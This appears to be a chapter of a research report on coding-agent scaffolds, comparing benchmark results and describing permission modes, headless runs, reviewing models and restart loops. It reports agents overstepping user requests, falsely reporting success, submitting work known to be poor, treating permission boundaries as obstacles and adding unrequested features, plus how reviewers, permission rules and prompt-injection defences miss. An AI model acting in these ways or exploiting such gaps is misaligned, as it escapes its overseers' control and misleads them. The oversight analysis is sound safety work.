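A fair test of whether a larger scaffold does better than mini-SWE-agent keeps the model, tasks and budget the same and changes only the scaffold. Few published comparisons do this. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of coding agents, points out that earlier studies of agent behaviour ran different agents on different models, so a difference between two agents could have come from the model or the scaffold. The budget matters because a scaffold that makes three attempts and submits the best one will usually beat a scaffold that makes one. A developer could get much of that gain by running the simple agent three times.

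### The narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects public results for the same models in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranged from 33.6% in an early version of SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, which takes the model through fixed stages of reproducing, locating and repairing a bug. The difference is 100 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Scores for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" in open-source scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, a difference of 22 issues.

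That second range mixes two models. The 73.2% comes from SWE-agent with Opus 4, while the 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent and the 77.6% for OpenHands come from Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5, the minimal mini-SWE-agent solves only four fewer issues than the much larger OpenHands, a gap of 0.8 points. Reducing the model's reasoning effort to medium lowers mini-SWE-agent's score by 2.4 points, three times that gap. With Opus 4, however, mini-SWE-agent scored 67.6%, 5.6 points below SWE-agent.

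Scores near the top of a scale also have less room to differ. To allow for this, the table shows what share of mini-SWE-agent's failures Anthropic's own scaffolds would have to turn into successes to account for the gap in scores. The scores are those that Guo and colleagues collected.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's scaffold | Gap in points | Gap as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures |
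|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The gap in points shrank by more than half, but the share of failures fell only from 23% to 18%, so much of the apparent convergence comes from measuring the gap in points. The comparison is still imperfect because the budgets probably differed. Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of company scaffolds partly to extra computing and to choosing among candidate solutions.

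Other benchmarks show large differences between scaffolds, even with recent models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets 89 tasks on a command line and checks each result with a script. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its public leaderboard with results in at least three scaffolds. For the median model, the best scaffold scored 13.6 points above the worst. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold found by automated search. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Gemini 3 Pro scored from 51.2% to 71.6% depending on the scaffold.

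These figures exaggerate the effect of the scaffold alone. Developers choose their own prompts and spending when they enter a leaderboard, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more of them enter. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness sent the model a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, while Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, sent 79,400 and scored 62.9%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated the contribution of scaffolds from another public leaderboard, but they call their work a first pass and could not separate the effects of individual components.

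### Changing only the scaffold

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran the test that comes closest to the ideal. Some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds made models look weaker than they are in the products Anthropic and OpenAI tune for them. METR (2026) therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain agent loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Each model had the same tasks and token budget in both scaffolds, with 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

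Triframe is a complex scaffold. Before every action, one model call gives advice, several others propose actions, and more calls rate the proposals to choose the best one. Codex has a better file-editing tool and a longer prompt than ReAct, but its loop is similar. The Opus half of the test therefore compared an elaborate product with a plain loop, while the GPT-5 half compared a product that has a fairly plain loop with an elaborate scaffold.

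METR compared the scaffolds' time horizons by resampling its results many times and recalculating them each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. METR had also found no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

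METR also checked whether the test had been unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks where the products had done much worse, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks. When it gave Claude Code four times the tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. However, METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough, and thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. It doubts that the improvement would be more than twofold, but even a twofold improvement would be large. The test is therefore good evidence that the products don't have an enormous advantage, but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

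Polished products like Codex and Claude Code might not help an unattended agent because OpenAI and Anthropic built them mainly for people who check in on the work. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user checking in could have told it to start again.

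Newer comparisons of coding agents also find small differences in success between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in scaffolds that include mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, an open-source agent with a small core. Across 642 tasks, the task explains 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages make the differences in success rates look smaller than they are, because each attempt either passes or fails and chance plays a large part. If about half of all attempts succeed, the percentages imply that success rates typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points for scaffolds and 8 for models. For the models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six pairs of scaffolds differed significantly, by 1.7 points.

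In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers at Sentient Labs ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and all but the largest difference could have been chance. Eight points is four tasks out of 50, so a test this small would miss many differences a user might care about.

The scaffold had a much clearer effect on cost. In the Sentient Labs experiment, tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which Sentient Labs links to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, even though mini-SWE-agent is known for its short loop. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million whatever the scaffold. Someone who runs an agent unattended every night may care more about a doubled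 bill than about one or two points of accuracy.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The strongest recent evidence that a scaffold can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how efficiently the player acts compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it doesn't publish. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

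The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. The headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the rows below give a fairer comparison.

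| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

A larger budget can't explain the difference, because the adapter was cheaper at every setting. The model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

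OpenAI had explained the likely mechanism in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the public games. After each move, the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

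OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show a difference in the same direction. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in it. OpenAI recommends retaining reasoning because it trains its models to work that way and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's condition is more informative about what an agent can do when a developer sets it up competently.

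Astra's score probably reflects a better model as well as the scaffold. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction but reached only 38.3%, while Astra reached at least 96.7%. The two sets of games differ, but probably not enough to explain so wide a gap. News reports, however, gave the model too much credit. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

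Claude Opus 5 may show a similar jump. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports a score of 99.95% with that model, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% is the scaffold maker's own figure, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's runs.

The ARC result shows that a scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance by withholding information the model needs, much as BabyAGI did when it left finished tasks out of its prompt. It doesn't show that a good scaffold is hard to write. As TNW notes, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and OpenAI credits the improvement with Sol to two settings.

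### Letting agents improve the scaffold

Even when improving a scaffold takes skilled work, an agent may be able to do some of it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from a scaffold whose only tool was the shell and ran it with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. One agent diagnosed failures from the logs. Another edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round of runs tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that hadn't worked. The editing agent could not change the model, its reasoning budget or the scoring program, so it could not raise the score that way.

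After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% in the same comparison, only about two tasks ahead of the shell-only starting point, while OpenCode scored 47.2%. (Barbaste and colleagues give the 71.9% as the evolved scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.)

Lin and colleagues improved and scored the scaffold on the same 89 tasks, and reported the best version from the ten rounds. Both choices tend to raise the reported score, because some edits may suit only those tasks and the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Without further changes, the finished scaffold solved 75.6% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, two more issues than the starting scaffold (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. Part of the original gain was therefore probably specific to Terminal-Bench, though SWE-bench Verified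 leaves little room for improvement.

The scaffold also helped other models on the Terminal-Bench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. This shows that the edits don't depend on quirks of GPT-5.4, though they may still depend on quirks of the tasks, which stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues added one type of edit at a time to the starting scaffold to find out which mattered. A memory of 12 lessons from earlier runs raised the score by 5.6 points, new tools by 3.3, and code that intervenes between steps by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the starting scaffold with only the memory added scored 63.3%, and the complete scaffold scored 53.3%. Lin and colleagues think several additions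 made the agent repeat the same final checks, which used up steps it needed for the work.

The editing agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of its predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke. Without a test suite to catch the damage, such an agent could easily make a scaffold worse while trying to improve it.

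In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard better against fitting the scaffold to the test by improving it on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. They report that their method beat human-designed agents in software engineering and three other areas. One small edit, a check for an empty patch, raised the success rate on SWE-bench by more than 2%. Agents had often committed their changes to the project's version history before submitting, which left the submitted patch empty.

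Other groups are automating the same work. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) discusses AutoHarness, which generates scaffold code, and Meta-Harness, which treats scaffold design as a search problem. Meta-Harness produced the highest score for Claude Opus 4.6 in the leaderboard data above. If these methods also work on unfamiliar tasks, a developer who can't tune a scaffold could pay to have a model do it.

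### Why the results differ

What the model gets to read explains the ARC-AGI-3 gap better than the scaffold's complexity does. In a short repair, the whole history fits in the context window, so a simple loop can send all of it. In a long game, the scaffold has to drop some of the history, and dropping the wrong parts can leave the model unable to learn from its own moves.

Longer tasks don't always reveal a difference between scaffolds, however. METR's agents could use millions of tokens, and the plain loop still matched Claude Code. The companies' products also don't remove the difficulty of long work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) asked agents to improve on the methods in five research projects, with up to 24 hours for each. Its GPT-5 agent beat the supplied baseline in one of 15 runs, and Claude Code and Codex were also unreliable. Those two used different models,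 so this is not a clean comparison of scaffolds.

Some of the smaller gains may come from agents checking their work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents that ran a test after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of the run held constant. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to reach a final test on tasks that are going well. Still, the result is consistent with the empty-patch check and with an edit by Lin and colleagues' system that forces a check before the agent finishes. A scaffold can make a model check its work if it tends not to, but will add little if the model already does so unprompted.

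Strong models can also build some of the tools a scaffold lacks. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own map readers, planners and search programs for the games, which a developer might once have written by hand. In one maze game, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and patrol movements.

Training complicates the comparison further, because a model may work best in the kind of scaffold its maker used in training. OpenAI's account of retained reasoning supports this, and so do GPT-5's scores on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which were 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent. But a model does not always do best in its maker's scaffold. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI.

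Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested models that other researchers had trained further on records of agents fixing bugs. The extra training brought little or no improvement on other programming tasks in Django, even though Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. They list several possible reasons for a high benchmark score, including a model's fit to a particular scaffold. Their experiment doesn't isolate that reason, but it suggests caution about treating a good score in one scaffold as evidence of general programming ability.

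Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether production scaffolds improve results under matched conditions. Returns may diminish, with the first additions to a scaffold helping a lot and later ones helping less. The experiment by Lin and colleagues gives this some support, since their additions gained less together than separately. But in the same experiment, OpenCode scored 22.5 points below a scaffold with only a shell, and two settings made a large difference to the ARC-AGI-3 score. The amount of code explains neither result. A more informative test would add one function at a time, such as retained reasoning, a final check or a memory of past runs, and measure each on short and long tasks with the same model and budget.

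## How do permission settings and headless modes take the person out of a coding agent?

Claude Code and Codex both offer several ways to reduce approval prompts, including modes that skip nearly all of them, much as AutoGPT's continuous mode did in 2023. The safety a user gives up in such a mode depends on how well people check the commands they are asked to approve.

### The path of one command

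Suppose the agent repairing a failing test tries to run the project's tests with `npm test`. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks rules that deny a command first, then rules that require asking a person, then rules that allow it. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a company denies every `aws` command, a developer can't exempt a harmless one by adding a rule that allows it.

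If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the scaffold runs commands from a built-in read-only set, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking, but asks the user before running most others. For `npm test`, for example, the user can accept the command, accept it and stop being asked about commands that begin that way, or refuse. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions in the same repository, so one keypress can let every future test run there proceed without approval. Many prompts also offer to switch the session to automatic review.

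The rules match a command's text rather than its effect, so a rule against `git push` misses the same push written with an extra option in the middle. A rule that allows anything beginning with `devbox run`, which runs other commands, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete the current folder. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule against a command is not a security boundary around the program.

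With automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user's rules still apply first, with some exceptions, and read-only actions and ordinary edits inside the project go ahead without review. The second model checks nearly everything else, and should block actions that exceed the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the scaffold goes back to asking the user.

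A *sandbox* limits what a command can reach once it runs. The operating system might let the command write only to the project folder and connect only to approved websites. A user can have either a sandbox or an approval gate without the other.

### Different defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex first restricts the agent with a sandbox, which by default blocks network access and usually confines the agent to the current workspace. A separate approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for approval. Under `on-request`, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all.

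Claude Code relies first on permissions, and its sandbox is off by default. When a user turns the sandbox on, it covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has set the program to exit instead.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
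| Usual check in an interactive session | A reviewing model, in recent versions | The user, when the agent needs to leave the sandbox |
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On, with no network access |
| Reviewing model | Auto mode | Auto-review, if the user selects it |
| No questions, but firm limits | `dontAsk`, which refuses whatever would need approval | `never`, with the sandbox on |
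| Almost no limits | `bypassPermissions` | Full access, which is `never` with the sandbox off |

Until August 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode. Auto mode then replaced it on most subscription plans, and later versions extended the change to interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` mode only for isolated environments and warns that it gives no protection against unintended actions. The user has to accept responsibility in a dialog before the first interactive session. A few checks remain in this mode. For instance, if the agent tries to delete the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes, so that an unattended session can keep working. Another setting removes this prompt too. In its 2025 documentation, OpenAI nicknamed full access "YOLO" and marked it "not recommended".

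Codex makes it easier than Claude Code to remove the person while still limiting what the agent can do. With approvals set to `never` and the sandbox on, a Codex agent can't ask for permission and can't reach the network. To get the equivalent in Claude Code, the developer has to list the permitted actions in advance or set up a container.

### When nobody can answer

In *headless mode*, an agent runs from a script, with no interactive session where a person could answer it. Developers use this mode in scheduled jobs and in build systems, which test and package software automatically. In Anthropic's Claude Code, headless runs start in Manual mode on every plan, even though interactive sessions now start with a reviewing model. If an action needs approval and no person or program can give it, Claude Code blocks the action and continues the run.

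The table shows what happens to three proposed actions in one headless run, according to the two companies' documentation. The last is a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

| Setting | Edit a source file | Run `npm test` | Force-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual, no extra rules | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Runs | Refused | Refused |
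| Claude Code, `dontAsk`, with rules allowing edits and `npm test` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Runs | Reviewing model decides | Blocked unless the user named it |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Codex, `never`, sandbox limited to the workspace | Runs | Runs without network access | Fails without network access |

With the settings in the top row, the agent can read the code and suggest a fix but can't apply it. To get a repaired test by morning, the developer has to decide the evening before what the agent may do. Headless mode can therefore still include human approval, but the developer gives it before seeing the commands.

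Refusals can also make a failed job harder to notice. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes headless runs ending after repeated blocks because there is nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the agent instead keeps working without the blocked action. A job that once stopped with an error may now finish with a step missing, and a developer has to check the list of refusals in the run's output to find out.

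Another program can answer permission requests in the person's place. Anthropic lets developers connect Claude Code to a host program that receives each request, and a run will wait for the host's reply unless the developer turns such requests off. Agents can also run other agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can use Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as interchangeable backends. Whether a person sees the inner agent's requests may then depend on how someone configured the outer agent.

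Claude Code also asks whether to trust the folder when a developer opens an unfamiliar project interactively, but headless runs skip this question. By default, a headless run executes the commands configured in the project and connects to the services the project lists. For scripts, Anthropic recommends "bare" mode, which ignores this configuration.

### How people use the settings

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The sample was everyone who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and used Claude Code interactively. People who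 reached 750 sessions in so few months were unusually heavy users, so part of the rise may be due to differences between them and other users that existed from the start. Manual approval was also still the default, and some users may have wanted less of it all along but only later found the setting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, meaning the time the agent works before handing back to the user, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. These figures cover interactive sessions, so they leave out the headless jobs in which long unattended runs would be most likely.

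Anthropic argued that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. It called this gap a "deployment overhang" and cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about 50% of the time. That figure is only loosely comparable to the length of an agent's turn, because an agent may finish the same work much faster than a person. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unattended with anything important.

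Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A likely explanation is that users who have turned off approval prompts can't stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it.

Anthropic's announcement making auto mode the default reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any code run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. The data don't show how many bypass sessions ran in containers, as Anthropic advises, and how many ran on laptops that held users' files.

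### What was an approval worth?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier count by Anthropic found 93%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

A person's 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve the other 99. OpenAI says its own reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and offers this as evidence that the system works well. Comparing the two reviewers requires knowing how many of the dangerous commands each one stops.

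In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode stopped by itself. Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

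However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk. A developer with a production database at stake would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the result would have to be very far off for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard, and the decline over a session is what one would expect as people tire.

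Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce the same pattern even if both methods were equally safe. In addition, a model graded the sessions, and the sample includes only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

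People seem to catch little when they answer routine prompts in a long session, so skipping those prompts mostly doesn't remove a real safeguard. The case for keeping other kinds of human control is stronger. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and can judge it against what they wanted. A rejected plan needn't be dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but the difference shows that people do use an approval step when the question is worth their attention.

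A permission prompt also keeps someone at the keyboard. A developer who approves every command without reading it may still notice that the agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong file. A session that runs overnight with no prompts loses this benefit, which the experiment did not measure because it tested only whether people refused a single planted command.

### The makers' reply

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly responded by asking people for approval less often. Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing* cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. OpenAI says that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Most actions run inside the sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges requests to leave it. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent's training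 rewards finishing the task, so the main agent may treat a boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that under the `never` policy the agent makes no requests, so the reviewer has nothing to review.

Anthropic's reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer directly. The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking, then checks anything it flagged more slowly, with written reasoning.

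In Anthropic's original tests, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 such actions overnight would be needlessly blocked about twice. The system missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorise a force-push. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

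A model that approves actions in a person's place looks better than a tired user who keeps clicking yes, and much better than no check at all, but perhaps worse than an attentive engineer. Unattended runs have no attentive engineer, so the sensible comparison there is with `bypassPermissions`, where nothing is checked.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found some weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

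Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode's reviewer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, full access raised the figure to 19.03%, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards contributed more to its resistance. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

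Auto mode also slightly limits the spread of unattended agents. By default, the reviewer blocks Claude from launching another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox, though the user can still start one directly.

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a command, but it has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* explains that an agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. Because Claude Code's shell sandbox restricts only shell commands, Anthropic says that the whole agent should run in a container or virtual machine when it is fully unattended. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal configuration in which employees can't turn the sandbox off, a reviewing agent handles requests, and unfamiliar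 websites need approval.

These limits hold only if someone has written them down as settings. Claude Code's reviewer also follows instructions given in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation before each decision to find them, so compaction can erase them for both the reviewer and the agent. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must hold, because the scaffold stores the rule outside the conversation.

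## How do schedulers and always-on agents start work without a person?

An agent with permission to act still needs a trigger. Developers have four common ways to start an agent without a typed request, and each leaves the person with fewer decisions about when the agent works.

### From a clock to an agent that picks its own time

Unix computers have had cron, a program that runs commands at set times, for decades. The user writes one line per job, starting with five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. This line runs a script at 2 a.m. from Monday to Friday:

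```
0 2 * * 1-5 /home/dev/fix-tests.sh
```

One crontab line is enough to run a coding agent unattended, if the script it calls starts the agent in headless mode. Cron works the same way whether the script copies a folder or rewrites a program.

Scheduled runs can also start late. Anthropic's desktop app skips them while the computer sleeps, then makes up only the most recent one it missed. A review scheduled for 9 a.m. may start at 11 p.m., so Anthropic suggests including instructions in the prompt for what the agent should do if it is late.

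An event trigger starts the agent when something changes elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring program detects too many errors in a live service and sends an alert to Claude Code. The agent compares the errors with recent code changes and opens a draft fix for the engineer on call to review. The developer chooses the task in advance, but not when or how often it runs.

An outsider may also write part of what the agent reads. Claude Code labels the text of an incoming alert as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. The label makes prompt injection harder, but it works only if the model follows it.

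A restart loop needs neither a time nor an event. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published the best-known one in July 2025 and named it Ralph, after a dim but persistent child in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, reproduces the whole script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

The script sends the text of PROMPT.md to Amp, a coding agent, and restarts Amp with the same text whenever it stops. If the model wrongly reports success, the next run may find what the last one missed, whereas an ordinary agent loop would have ended. Huntley told LinearB that the idea had made him feel sick, because it was "so simple that I could see where it could go".

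The script can't detect success either, so it runs until someone stops it. Huntley calls leaving it on too long "overbaking". When that happens, the agent runs out of useful work and adds things nobody requested, such as support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers).

An agent can also choose when to run next. If a user of Claude Code types `/loop` with a task but no interval, then after each pass the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour and prints the reason. It might wait two minutes while a build finishes and an hour when nothing is happening. According to Anthropic, the model can also end the loop when the task is complete. If it neither schedules another run nor ends the loop, Claude Code runs it once more about 20 minutes later, then ends the loop if the model again does neither.

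A person still starts the first run, and the scaffold still sets limits on later ones. A Claude Code loop expires after seven days, so a forgotten one doesn't run indefinitely. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, a loop stops after 100 runs by default, though the user can remove this limit by setting it to zero (*Recurring Loops (/loop)*).

### How notes on disk carry a task across runs

Each run of a Ralph loop starts with an empty context window, but the files from earlier runs are still on disk. Dex used a Ralph loop to tidy the code of a web interface. He and a colleague first spent about an hour on a document of coding standards. He then started the loop with a prompt instructing the agent to make the code match the document. The agent wrote a plan, REACT_REFACTOR_PLAN.md, and worked through it for six hours.

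Suppose such a plan lists 40 components. On the first run, the agent writes the list. On the second, it finds nothing ticked, so it repairs the first component and ticks it. On the third, it finds one tick and moves on to the next component. On every run, the agent can therefore read a list of finished work, which BabyAGI's script left out of its prompt.

The script also sends all of PROMPT.md at the start of each short run, so an instruction such as "leave the payment code alone" can't be lost in a summary of a long conversation. Short runs cost less too, because there is less history to resend. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten runs of ten steps send 550,000 tokens, while one run of 100 steps sends about 5 million. The real saving is smaller, since each new run has to reread the plan and some of the code.

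The method works only if the notes are accurate. If the agent ticks off a component it has broken, later runs will probably skip it. The work also has to divide into pieces that each fit in one run. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes the technique as breaking development into many small tasks and having the agent tackle them one at a time.

Dex reports mixed results. His colleagues mostly liked the tidied code, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes and they never merged it. He now runs such jobs once a night and merges one small change each morning. In another test, he had one loop write the specifications for a productivity app and a second loop build it, and read neither the specifications nor the code. "The output sucked," he writes, and the specifications were "way off base". Huntley's loop, however, built a programming language called Cursed, with a compiler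 written in Cursed itself. These accounts come from enthusiasts and don't include a success rate.

Anthropic released its own Ralph plugin in December 2025. Dex found that it kept failing unless he turned off Claude Code's permission checks. He also thought the plugin missed the point of Ralph, which he saw as dividing the work among fresh context windows, not running forever.

### OpenClaw and its heartbeat

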